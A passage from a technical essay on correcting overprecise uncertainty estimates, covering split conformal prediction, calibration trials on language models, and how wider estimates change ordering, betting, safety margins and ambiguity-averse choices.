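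But the agent has to choose which quantity's interval to widen. Suppose a surveyor is 90% sure that the side of a square plot is between 8 and 12 metres, with a median of 10. The surveyor must then also be 90% sure that the plot's area is between 64 and 144 square metres, with a median of 100. If the surveyor should widen intervals by a factor of 2, based on past record, the surveyor can apply that factor in several ways.

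| What the surveyor stretches | New 90% range for the side (m) | New 90% range for the area (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| The side | 6 to 14 | 36 to 196 |
| The area | 5.3 to 13.7 | 28 to 188 |
| The logarithm of either | 6.4 to 14.4 | 41 to 207 |

Each row is coherent on its own, but a surveyor who widened the intervals for the side and the area separately would give two different probabilities to the same event. If the original beliefs about the side follow a normal distribution, widening the interval for the side gives a 5% chance that the side is shorter than 6 metres, while widening the interval for the area gives a 7.5% chance that the area is below 36 square metres.

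Logarithms solve the problem for squares, because the logarithm of the area is twice the logarithm of the side. They also rule out negative areas, whereas stretching the range for the area by a factor of 3 would put its lower end at −8 square metres. They don't work for a quantity like profit, which can be negative. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer any of these choices, so the agent has to look at its record. A sensible choice is a quantity whose past errors, divided by the stated spread, looked much the same from one case to the next.

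Han and Budescu instead add up a distribution's probabilities from the lowest range of values to the highest, apply a curve to the running totals, and subtract neighbouring totals to get the corrected probability of each range. The curve rises from 0 to 1, so the new probabilities are never negative and always add up to 1. In one of their examples, an expert surveyed by the European Central Bank assigned probabilities of 15%, 50%, 30% and 5% to four neighbouring ranges of inflation. The correction changed these to 13%, 27%, 34% and 26%. They had tuned the curve to the actual outcome, so this example shows how the method works but doesn't test it.

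The correction moved the forecast upwards as well as spreading it out, because the survey had nine ranges and the curve pulls the running totals towards 1/9. Adding from the highest range instead would have given 43%, 33%, 17% and 7% with the same curve. A curve that treats p and 1 − p symmetrically, like the one for yes-or-no events, gives the same answer whether the adding starts from the lowest range or the highest.

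### Taking the width from past errors

The shop's factor of 1.95 relies on a normal curve. Split conformal prediction is a way to set the width of an interval without assuming any particular distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out as an algorithm:

1. Use one set of past cases to build the forecasting method.
2. Take a second set of n cases, the calibration cases, and give each forecast a score that is higher the further it was from the truth.
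3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For a coverage of 1 − α, find the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, report all the values whose score would be no higher than that.

Suppose the shop scores each of its ten past forecasts by dividing the size of the error by the standard deviation it had stated, and gets 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9 and 3.6. Six of the ten scores are below 1.645, so the shop's 90% intervals contained the true value 60% of the time, as before. The next forecast again has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

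| Target coverage | Position in the list | Score | Range for demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 × 11 = 8.8, so 9th | 2.9 | 71 to 129 |
| 90% | 0.90 × 11 = 9.9, so 10th | 3.6 | 64 to 136 |
| 95% | 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, so 11th | none | unlimited |

There is no eleventh score, so the method can't give a finite 95% range. It needs at least 19 calibration cases for a 95% range and at least 99 for a 99% range. The earlier model, which treated the widening factor as uncertain, gave a 95% range of 57 to 143 from ten errors, but only because the shop had assumed its errors follow a normal curve.

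The guarantee assumes that the eleven cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh. The chance that it is among the nine lowest is 9/11, or about 82%, which meets the 80% target. If no two scores are equal, coverage can't exceed the target by more than 1/(n + 1). *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this limit alongside the guarantee.

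The argument holds however bad the forecasts are, although bad forecasts lead to wide ranges. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in using the method. If the shop used the raw size of each error as the score, all its ranges would have the same width. Dividing each error by the stated standard deviation makes the ranges wider in weeks the shop considers harder to predict.

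### Trials on language models

Epstein and colleagues tried split conformal prediction on language models with the FermiEval benchmark. Its questions come from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition, and ask for rough magnitudes, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models answered with a range of powers of ten. Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time. The main models were small, cheap ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

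The score for each question was the distance from the right answer to the nearer end of the range, with a minus sign if the answer was inside. For 99% coverage, the algorithm took the 496th smallest of the 500 scores and moved both ends of every new range outwards by that amount. After this correction, coverage on the test questions was close to the target at every level.

Since coverage alone doesn't make intervals useful, Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler interval score, which penalises both width and misses:

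score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the truth.

The distance is zero if the interval contains the truth, and lower scores are better. These are the averages for the three main models:

| Target coverage | Cost of missing by one power of ten | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 29.3 | 21.9 |
| 95% | 40 | 59.5 | 43.0 |
| 99% | 200 | 292.7 | 118.8 |

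The correction reduced the score by 59% at the 99% level and by about a quarter at the other two levels. All the answers in the benchmark lie between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, so giving that entire range every time would score 200, which is better than the models' uncorrected 99% ranges scored. The corrected 99% ranges scored 118.8, but a range that spanned 118.8 powers of ten and always contained the answer would score the same. The correction fixed the coverage but added little information about the answers.

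Part of the problem may be how the models report their uncertainty. Epstein and colleagues also built ranges directly from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to different answers as it started to write. Those 90% ranges contained the truth 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the ranges the model had stated, and they needed no calibration questions. But they came with no guarantee, and their interval score at that level was worse (33.3 against 27.9).

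Newer models have been overprecise too. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for statistics such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Split conformal prediction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases, but typically made the intervals four to ten times as wide.

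Each of these corrections used at most 30 calibration questions. With 30 scores, the 95% rule selects the largest, so a single very inaccurate answer can determine the width of every corrected interval. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions, but with 15, even the largest score guarantees only 15/16 coverage, or about 94%, which is short of the 95% target.

### Coverage on average

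Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average, so its intervals can still fail for a particular group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's 95% intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for everyone under 25, because unusually good coverage among older patients can make up for the failures among younger ones.

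The doctor might want the 95% to hold for every patient, given their age, symptoms and family history. No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, the doctor will almost never have seen a patient exactly like the next one, and the record can't rule out that this patient will respond quite differently from similar people. A method that gave the guarantee would need intervals of infinite average length.

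A seemingly more modest goal is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. The doctor could achieve this by giving everyone a 99.5% interval. At most 0.5% of all patients would then fall outside their intervals, and even if they all belonged to the same group, they would be at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this wasteful one if it must guarantee that coverage for every possible group of that size.

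An agent can do better by deciding in advance which groups matter. The shop could calibrate ordinary weeks and holiday weeks separately, but it would need 19 past forecasts of each kind to get finite 95% ranges.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven language models by asking for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about future quantities in the news, such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave intervals that contained the answer 79.1% of the time. For most of the models, this coverage was above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000. A single correction that raised average coverage to 90% could easily leave the intervals for large numbers too narrow and make those for small numbers wider than necessary, so the two would need separate calibration.

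The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration records the agent might have had (*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, 2025). The shop has only one record, and the errors in it may have been unusually small. If the ten errors are independent, there is a one in ten chance that the shop's 90% range will contain less than 79% of future demand. This risk is much smaller with a long record. With 500 calibration cases, as in FermiEval, a 99% range has only about a 3% chance of covering less than 98% of future cases.

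### New cases that differ from the old

The argument about ranks fails if the new case doesn't resemble the old ones. If all ten of the shop's errors date from ordinary months, then once a recession begins, the next error is no longer equally likely to take any rank. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that the calibration scores need to be representative of the scores that will arise in use. Hobor and colleagues warn that their corrections may not carry over to groups of questions they didn't calibrate on. Savage's worry about experts who anticipate the correction also applies. Rules that adjust the width after every miss don't require exchangeability, but they control only the average miss rate over time.

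Even when the cases are exchangeable, the method has to follow the algorithm exactly. Sheng and colleagues compared nine variants on ratings that language models gave to pieces of text, aiming for 90% coverage. On four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 answers each, one variant averaged between 69% and 79% coverage with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They had split the data at random 30 times, which should make the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so the shortfall probably comes from how that variant built its intervals. An agent should check a corrected interval on fresh cases before relying on it.

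### An interval is not a full set of beliefs

To calculate an expected utility, the shop needs a probability for each level of demand, which a coverage guarantee doesn't provide. The shop's 80% range of 71 to 129 has an average coverage of 9/11, so about 18% of outcomes fall outside it. The chance of demand above 129 is about 9% if those outcomes are evenly divided between the two sides, and about 18% if they are all on the high side. This difference matters to a shop that loses heavily when it runs out of stock.

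The agent could run the method at every level from 0 to 100% to get a series of ranges, each inside the next. According to *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions* (2026), such a series still fits a whole family of distributions. *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* (2026) starts from another approach, which produces a full cumulative distribution that is calibrated on average. To use this approach, the shop would record whether each past error was too high or too low.

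With ten past errors, this distribution rises in ten steps. It assigns a probability of 1/11 to demand beyond the largest error on the high side, but it doesn't specify whether that means ten extra customers or a thousand. The shop could fill this gap by assuming a shape for the tail, but split conformal prediction was meant to avoid that kind of assumption.

An agent that doesn't want to make that assumption can act on the interval alone. For a risk-averse agent that knows only the interval and its coverage, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) recommends the action whose worst outcome inside the interval is best. No other rule gives a better guarantee across all the distributions consistent with that coverage. But a shop that follows this rule can't use its belief that demand is more likely to be near 100 than near 71.

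## When does a wider estimate change the best action?

The shop can stretch its whole demand forecast, keeping the mean at 100 and raising the standard deviation from 10 to 19.5, and then recalculate the expected utility of each action. Whether the best action changes depends on how the payoff varies with demand.

### Payoffs that rise in a straight line

Suppose the shop can buy each unit for 5 after a customer has asked for it, and sell it for 10. It never runs out and never has leftovers, so it earns 5 per customer. Renting a stall for the season costs 450. If X is demand, the expected profit is

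E(5X − 450) = 5 × E(X) − 450 = 50.

Only the mean of X matters, so the shop should rent the stall whichever forecast it uses. The mean is also all that matters for any other payoff of the form a + bX. If every available action has a payoff like this, symmetric widening can't change which one is best, provided it preserves the mean. The surveyor who stretched a range on a logarithmic scale would raise the expected area of the plot, which could change the best action even when the payoffs are linear.

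When a choice depends on a yes-or-no event, each option's expected utility is linear in the event's probability. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) gives the example of choosing a wedding venue months ahead. Suppose the outdoor venue has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and the indoor venue has a utility of 6 either way. The outdoor venue is better whenever the chance of rain is below 40%. A couple who correct their estimate from 20% to 30% should still book it. If the correct probability is 45%, booking outdoors lowers their expected utility by (0.45 − 0.40) × 10 = 0.5 units.

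### How much to order

When the shop has to order in advance, its profit is no longer linear in demand, because it can't sell more than it has ordered. The shop should keep adding units until the expected profit from one more equals the expected waste:

(price − cost) × P(demand > order) = cost × P(demand ≤ order).

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, P(demand ≤ order) must equal the critical fraction, (price − cost) ÷ price. For a normal forecast, the best order is 100 + z × standard deviation, where z is the point on the standard normal curve with the critical fraction of the probability below it. z is 1.28 for a critical fraction of 0.9, zero for 0.5 and −1.28 for 0.1. The profits below assume that the corrected forecast is right.

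| Unit cost | Critical fraction | Order on stated forecast | Order on corrected forecast | Expected profit from stated order | Expected profit from corrected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 113 | 125 | 857 | 866 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 422 | 422 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 87 | 75 | 57 | 66 |

Widening the demand estimate raises the shop's best order when running out costs more than having leftovers, and lowers it when leftovers cost more. The correction adds about 8.5 to profit in both cases, which is 1% of the profit when units are cheap and 13% when they are expensive.

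At a unit cost of 5, the order stays the same, but a wider estimate can still change whether the shop should open. Its stated forecast implies an expected profit of 460 before rent, which would justify paying 450 in rent for the stall. The corrected forecast implies 422, so the shop should stay closed.

Uncertainty about the widening factor matters little here. When the factor is estimated from ten errors, the order at a critical fraction of 0.9 rises only from 125 to 127. A shop that trusted its mean and standard deviation but doubted that demand was normal could order for the worst distribution with that mean and standard deviation, as Herbert Scarf proposed in 1958. However, *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) warns that the mean and standard deviation may be wrong as well.

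Ordering 12 units too few costs little because the profit curve is almost flat near the best order. Aldous and Bruss show that when an action can vary smoothly, the loss from a wrong probability typically grows with the square of the error, so an agent that is only slightly overprecise loses very little. They exclude unlikely events with large consequences from this rule.

### Safety margins

Floods are one such event. Suppose engineers forecast a river's peak level and build a wall three stated standard deviations above it. Under a normal curve, the river has a 0.13% chance of topping the wall. If their record implies a widening factor of 1.95, the wall is 3 ÷ 1.95 = 1.54 standard deviations above the forecast. The chance of a flood is then about 6%, or 46 times as high, with the same forecast peak.

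Widening the estimate can easily reverse a decision. If a flood would cost the town 50 million and raising the wall enough to rule one out would cost 1 million, the town should leave the wall alone under the stated forecast, because the expected loss is only about 70,000. Under the corrected forecast, the expected loss is 3.1 million, so the town should raise the wall unless a cheap second opinion could settle the matter first.

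The engineers would need a margin of 5.85 stated standard deviations to bring the chance back to 0.13%, or about 7.7 if they had estimated the factor from only ten errors. Neither figure is very trustworthy, because both depend mostly on the assumed shape of the error distribution. Even a hundred errors contain almost no direct evidence about events that should happen once in 740 forecasts.

An agent can also choose between options by their safety margins. In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) scores each option by how far its estimate exceeds the minimum requirement, divided by its stated error. Suppose a town needs at least 80 units of water a day. One well should supply 100 units with an error of 10, for a score of 2, and another should supply 90 with an error of 4, for a score of 2.5. If both errors should be 1.95 times as large, both scores shrink by the same factor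 and the second well is still safer. But its chance of falling short, assuming normal errors, rises from 0.6% to 10%, so the town might now want to drill both. If only the second well's error is understated by that factor, its score drops to 1.28 and the first well becomes safer.

### How much to bet

Suppose a bettor expects the home team to win by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 12. This gives the team a 60% chance of winning. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.95 leaves the expected margin at 3 points but puts more of the probability below zero, so the chance of winning falls to 55%.

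The bettor can stake any share of their wealth at even money, meaning that a win pays as much as a loss costs. Someone who cared only about average wealth would stake everything at 60% and also at 55%, since both are favourable. But a person who repeatedly stakes everything will sooner or later lose it all. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth instead. If the bettor stakes a share a, a win multiplies their wealth by 1 + a and a loss multiplies it by 1 − a. With a probability p of winning, the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, is

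g(a) = p × ln(1 + a) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − a).

At the maximum, the slope is zero:

p ÷ (1 + a) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − a), and therefore a = 2p − 1.

So the bettor should stake 20% of their wealth at 60% and 10% at 55%.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet if the chance is 60% | Growth per bet if the chance is 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.88% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 1.50% | 0.50% |
| 20% | 2.01% | −0.01% |
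| 30% | 1.47% | −1.62% |

Suppose a bettor starts with $1,000 and stakes 20% of their current money on each of 100 even-odds bets. They believe their chance of winning each bet is 60%, so they expect 60 wins, which would leave them with about $7,500. If the true chance is 55% and they win 55 bets, they end up with $986. Staking 10% each time would have left them with about $1,650.

For small edges, Aldous and Bruss write the growth rate as approximately 2(δ² − ξ²), where δ is the amount by which the true probability exceeds one half and ξ is the bettor's error. Overstating the edge twofold makes ξ equal to δ, so growth is zero. Any greater overstatement makes the bettor's wealth shrink.

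The usual remedy is fractional Kelly staking, or betting a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends it because a gambler may have overestimated their advantage. Half the Kelly stake is exactly right for our overconfident bettor. If their 60% estimate were correct, it would still give them about three quarters of the maximum growth. In *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, Baker and McHale found that shrinking the stake to allow for uncertainty improved results on tennis bets. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, got the highest returns from a method that allowed for errors in the estimates and bet much less than standard Kelly.

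*Never Go Full Kelly* gives a rule of thumb for the fraction, based on Baker and McHale's work, which can be written as

fraction = 1 ÷ (1 + (error ÷ edge)²).

With an edge of 10 percentage points and a stated error of 5, the bettor should use 80% of the Kelly stake. If the error is 1.95 times as large, the fraction falls to 51%. A bettor who understates the error will therefore bet too much even after applying this rule.

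A commenter on that post objected that a well-calibrated bettor has no reason to shrink the stake at all. This seems right if the probability already includes the correction. The growth rate is linear in p, so being unsure whether the true chance is 50% or 60% gives the same best stake as being sure that it is 55%. At even money, halving the stake at 60% is in fact the same as betting the full Kelly stake at 55%. The bettor can correct the probability or shrink the stake, but doing both for the same reason counts the doubt twice. (Someone who dislikes large swings in wealth may have a separate reason to bet less.)

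Wider estimates can also stop a Kelly bettor from betting. Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner note in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (2017) that when a gamble's possible outcomes have no limit, the theory can recommend a stake of zero. If losses can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny stake might wipe out the bettor's wealth, and the logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity. A small even-money bet can't wipe out the bettor's wealth, because the bettor never loses more than the stake.

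### Choosing among many options

An agent choosing among many options by their estimated values tends to pick one it has overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three options are all worth zero and the agent's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an agent that picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than it estimated. With ten options, the expected shortfall is 1.54.

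The proof doesn't require the options to be equally good. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so it must be overestimated by at least as much. The best option is overestimated by zero on average, so the chosen one is overestimated by zero or more on average. The effect weakens as the options move apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that if three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and its expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave the expected disappointment as 0.22.

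A result worse than the agent expected doesn't by itself mean that the agent chose badly, as Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in valuing the winner from the loss caused by picking the wrong option. In its simulations of experiments with two treatments, picking the one with the best average result did well at limiting that loss. But the error in valuing the winner matters if the agent must also decide whether the winner is worth its cost.

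Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the agent believed beforehand. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the agent should move each estimate towards its prior expectation, keeping only this share of the difference:

share kept = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²).

titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, tried this on simulated charities whose true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. Half had errors with a standard deviation of 50, and the other half, the speculative ones, had errors of 200. Picking the highest raw estimate led to a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. The correction kept 80% of each estimate in the first group and 20% in the second, and it saved more lives on average.

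The formula only works if the agent knows how large its errors are. Suppose the agent is comparing two charities from a population like titotal's and should multiply both stated errors by 1.95.

| Charity | Raw estimate | Stated error | Value using stated error | Value using widened error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 150 | 50 | 120 | 77 |
| Speculative | 250 | 100 | 125 | 52 |

The agent that trusts its stated errors corrects too little for the curse and picks the speculative charity. Widening both errors by the same factor reverses the ranking, because it shrinks the less certain estimate by a larger proportion.

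In practice, the agent usually has to estimate the spread of true values too, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the speculative charities' true effects have a standard deviation of 100 and the errors have one of 195. The estimates will then have a standard deviation of √(100² + 195²) ≈ 219. An agent that believes its errors have a standard deviation of 100 will attribute the rest of this variation to real differences between charities. It will infer that the true effects have a standard deviation of 195 and keep 79% of each estimate, when it should keep 21%.

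Other adjustments may already cover part of the problem. titotal reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell multiplies its estimate of the benefits of deworming by 0.13, largely because the estimate rests on a single experiment. titotal thinks a further correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake. Shared errors also call for a smaller correction, because if all the estimates are too high by the same amount, their ranking stays the same and picking the highest adds no extra bias.

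An agent that doesn't trust its error estimates can avoid using them. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) describes how to make two independent estimates of each option's value, choose an option using the first, and value it using the second. If the second estimates are right on average, the valuation of the chosen option will also be right on average, however large the errors are. But the agent uses only half its evidence to choose, so it will pick the wrong option more often.

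## What does planning for the worst plausible case achieve?

The shop estimated its widening factor of 1.95 from ten past errors, so the true factor could easily be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4. A Bayesian shop would give each factor a probability and average over them. But the shop has already been wrong about its own uncertainty, so it may not trust those probabilities either. It could instead choose the order that does best under the least favourable factor in the range, which requires no probabilities.

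### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and a winning bet pays a dollar.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of credences fits both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers the first bet to the second must think red is more likely than black. Someone who prefers the fourth bet to the third must have

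P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow),

and must therefore think black is more likely than red.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that people who choose this way are acting deliberately and consistently. They show ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Their choices violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom of Leonard Savage's expected utility theory. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some event, that payment shouldn't affect the choice between them. A yellow ball pays nothing on either of the first two bets and a dollar on either of the last two, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, considers the common pattern defensible for a rational person, at least when the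 stakes are high. The pattern can also lead to dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent no longer wants to carry out its own plan.

### Maxmin expected utility

An agent can get Ellsberg's pattern by scoring each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning, since 1/3 beats 0 and 2/3 beats 1/3. The general rule is maxmin expected utility. The agent keeps a set C of probability distributions, works out the expected utility of an option f under each of them, and scores the option by the lowest result:

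V(f) = minimum over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

It then chooses the option with the highest score.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. Ordinary expected utility relies on an independence axiom, which says that if you prefer f to g, you should also prefer a coin toss between f and a third option h to a coin toss between g and h. The urn shows how this can fail. Suppose f, g and h are bets on red, black and yellow. A coin toss between black and yellow wins with a probability of exactly 1/3, because black and yellow balls together always make up two thirds of the urn. A coin toss between red and yellow could win with a probability as low as 1/6. A maxmin agent therefore prefers red to black, but prefers the coin toss between black and yellow to the one between red and yellow.

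Gilboa and Schmeidler replaced the independence axiom with a weaker one, certainty-independence, which applies only when the option being mixed in pays the same whatever happens, since a constant payment can't hedge anything. A second axiom, uncertainty aversion, captures the appeal of hedging by requiring a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions, such as a consistent ranking of all the options, these axioms imply that the agent acts as if it were applying the maxmin rule to some set of distributions.

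The axioms don't determine which set of distributions to use. For the shop, a natural choice is every normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation between 14 and 34. Expected profit falls as the spread rises, so the least favourable distribution is always the widest. At a unit cost of 9, the maxmin shop orders 56 units, compared with 75 at the best estimate of the factor. The shop ignores everything in its record except the upper end of the range, which depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The 95% range for the factor is 1.4 to 3.4. A 99% range would reach 4.2, and the order would fall to 46.

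### Doubting every model

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent separate three kinds of uncertainty. An agent faces risk when it knows the probabilities but not the outcome. It faces ambiguity when it has several models and doesn't know how much weight to give each. It faces misspecification when its models are flawed in ways it can't identify. The urn involves ambiguity but not misspecification, because the number of black balls must be one of 61 possibilities. The shop can't be as confident that one of its normal distributions is right. For example, a rival might open next door and split demand into two peaks.

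Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, offer a criterion for an agent in this position. The agent has a set Q of models that it can defend, such as the shop's normal distributions or a government's climate models. It also considers every other distribution p, but with a penalty c(p, q) that grows with the distance from the nearest model q in Q:

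V(f) = minimum over p of [E_p[u(f)] + minimum over q in Q of c(p, q)].

The penalty makes remote possibilities count for less, and distributions in Q carry no penalty. If the penalty for every other distribution is infinite, the formula reduces to maxmin expected utility over Q. A maxmin agent can therefore be very cautious about which of its models is right and still ignore the possibility that all of them are wrong.

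Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that certainty-independence rules out this second kind of caution, so they weaken that assumption further. Their version lets a ranking change when the share of a constant payment in the mixture changes, so the agent may accept a gamble at low stakes and reject the same gamble at high stakes. That seems reasonable, since raising the stakes increases the damage from a wrong model without making the model any less plausible.

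They also assume an axiom called caution, under which an agent should choose a sure option over an uncertain one unless all its models favour the uncertain one. This is harder to accept for an agent whose estimates are merely too narrow, because the axiom always settles disagreement among the models in favour of the sure option. The shop has erred in both directions, and nothing in its record suggests that uncertain options usually turn out worse than expected.

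### The multiplier criterion

In the simplest version, the agent has a single model q, and the penalty is a positive number λ times the relative entropy of p from q:

R(p‖q) = sum over outcomes y of p(y) × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y)).

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are the same. It is larger when data from p would more quickly reveal that q is wrong. Hansen and Sargent took this approach from control theory, where engineers design systems that still work when the model of the machine is slightly off. The agent scores each option by

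V = minimum over p of [E_p(u) + λ × R(p‖q)].

A small λ makes departures from the model cheap, so the agent is more cautious. To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to each p(y), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1:

u(y) + λ × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y)) + constant = 0.

The worst-case distribution is therefore

p(y) = q(y) × exp(−u(y)/λ) ÷ Z, where Z = E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

It moves probability from good outcomes to bad ones. Taking logarithms gives λ × ln(p(y) ÷ q(y)) = −u(y) − λ × ln Z. The average of this under p is the penalty, and adding it to E_p(u) cancels the utility terms, leaving

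V = −λ × ln E_q[exp(−u/λ)].

*Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) gives the example of a risky action that has a 70% chance of yielding a utility of 1 and otherwise yields 0. With λ = 1, the agent evaluates the action as though the chance of success were about 46%. Adding the penalty of 0.12 gives a score of 0.58, so the agent still prefers this action to a sure utility of 0.4.

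A multiplier agent with one model doesn't necessarily reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. If its model gives each colour a probability of 1/3, bets on red and black get the same score, because the formula uses only the probabilities in q. The agent needs more than one model to treat red and black differently. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) note in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* that the sure-thing principle, which Ellsberg's subjects violate, distinguishes multiplier preferences within this family.

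### Why the penalty is too small for an overprecise agent

Suppose that utility is normally distributed under the agent's model, with mean m and standard deviation s. For a normal distribution,

E_q[exp(−u/λ)] = exp(−m/λ + s²/(2λ²)),

and so

V = m − s²/(2λ).

The agent subtracts a multiple of the variance it computes from its own model, so an overprecise agent subtracts too little. If its standard deviation should be 1.95 times as large, the penalty should be 3.8 times as large. When the agent compares options, the penalty falls furthest short for those whose uncertainty the agent has understated most.

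This can change a decision. The stall from the earlier example, where the shop buys units only as customers ask for them, had an expected profit of 50. The shop earns 5 per customer, so the stated standard deviation of 10 customers becomes a standard deviation of 50 in profit. If utility equals profit and λ is 50, the penalty is 2,500 ÷ 100 = 25. The stall then scores 50 − 25 = 25, so the shop should rent it. With the corrected standard deviation of 97.5 in profit, the penalty is 95 and the stall scores −45, so the shop should stay at home. At ten times the stakes, the shop would refuse even with the uncorrected standard deviation, because the expected profit would rise to 500 and the penalty to 2,500.

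The uncorrected shop's worst case also addresses the wrong kind of error. It is a normal distribution with mean profit m − s²/λ and the same standard deviation s. For the stall, that means a demand forecast centred on 90 instead of 100, with a 90% interval from about 74 to 106, exactly as wide as the original. The criterion therefore protects the shop against a forecast that is too high, although the shop's past forecasts have been too narrow. If the shop had to order in advance, the worst case would still start from the stated spread and would again move probability towards low demand, because profit from a given order never falls as demand rises.

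Relative entropy also limits which mistakes the agent can guard against. It is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to something the agent's own distribution, q, rules out, so an agent that gives recessions zero probability gets no protection from them.

The shop could widen its model before applying the criterion, or keep the stated spread and divide λ by 3.8. For a normal payoff, both give the same score. Either way, the shop has to get the widening factor from its record, because a general fear of misspecification doesn't determine it. Andrews and colleagues propose a criterion that could use such information directly. It considers only distributions that satisfy certain known facts, then penalises their distance from the model. An overprecise agent could include the standard deviation implied by its record among those facts. Andrews and colleagues also find that,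 without such constraints, the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate remains optimal in large samples with squared-error loss, so someone who fears misspecification may have no reason to change their estimate.

### Scarf's rule for ordering stock

Herbert Scarf's 1958 rule, which came up earlier, plans for the worst distribution that has a given mean and standard deviation.

*Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) derives the rule from a limit on the expected shortage. For an order q, the shortage is half the sum of |D − q| and D − q, where D is demand. The average of |D − q| can't exceed the square root of the average of (D − q)². With mean μ and standard deviation σ, this gives

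expected shortage ≤ ½ × [√(σ² + (q − μ)²) − (q − μ)].

Substituting the limit into the shop's expected profit and setting the slope to zero gives the best order. If η is the critical fraction, then

order = μ + (σ/2) × (2η − 1) ÷ √(η(1 − η)).

At a critical fraction of 0.9, the last part of the formula is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67. With the corrected standard deviation of 19.5, the order is 100 + (19.5 ÷ 2) × 2.67 = 126, only one unit more than the order for a normal distribution.

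| Critical fraction | Order if demand is normal | Order under Scarf's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 63 | 0 |
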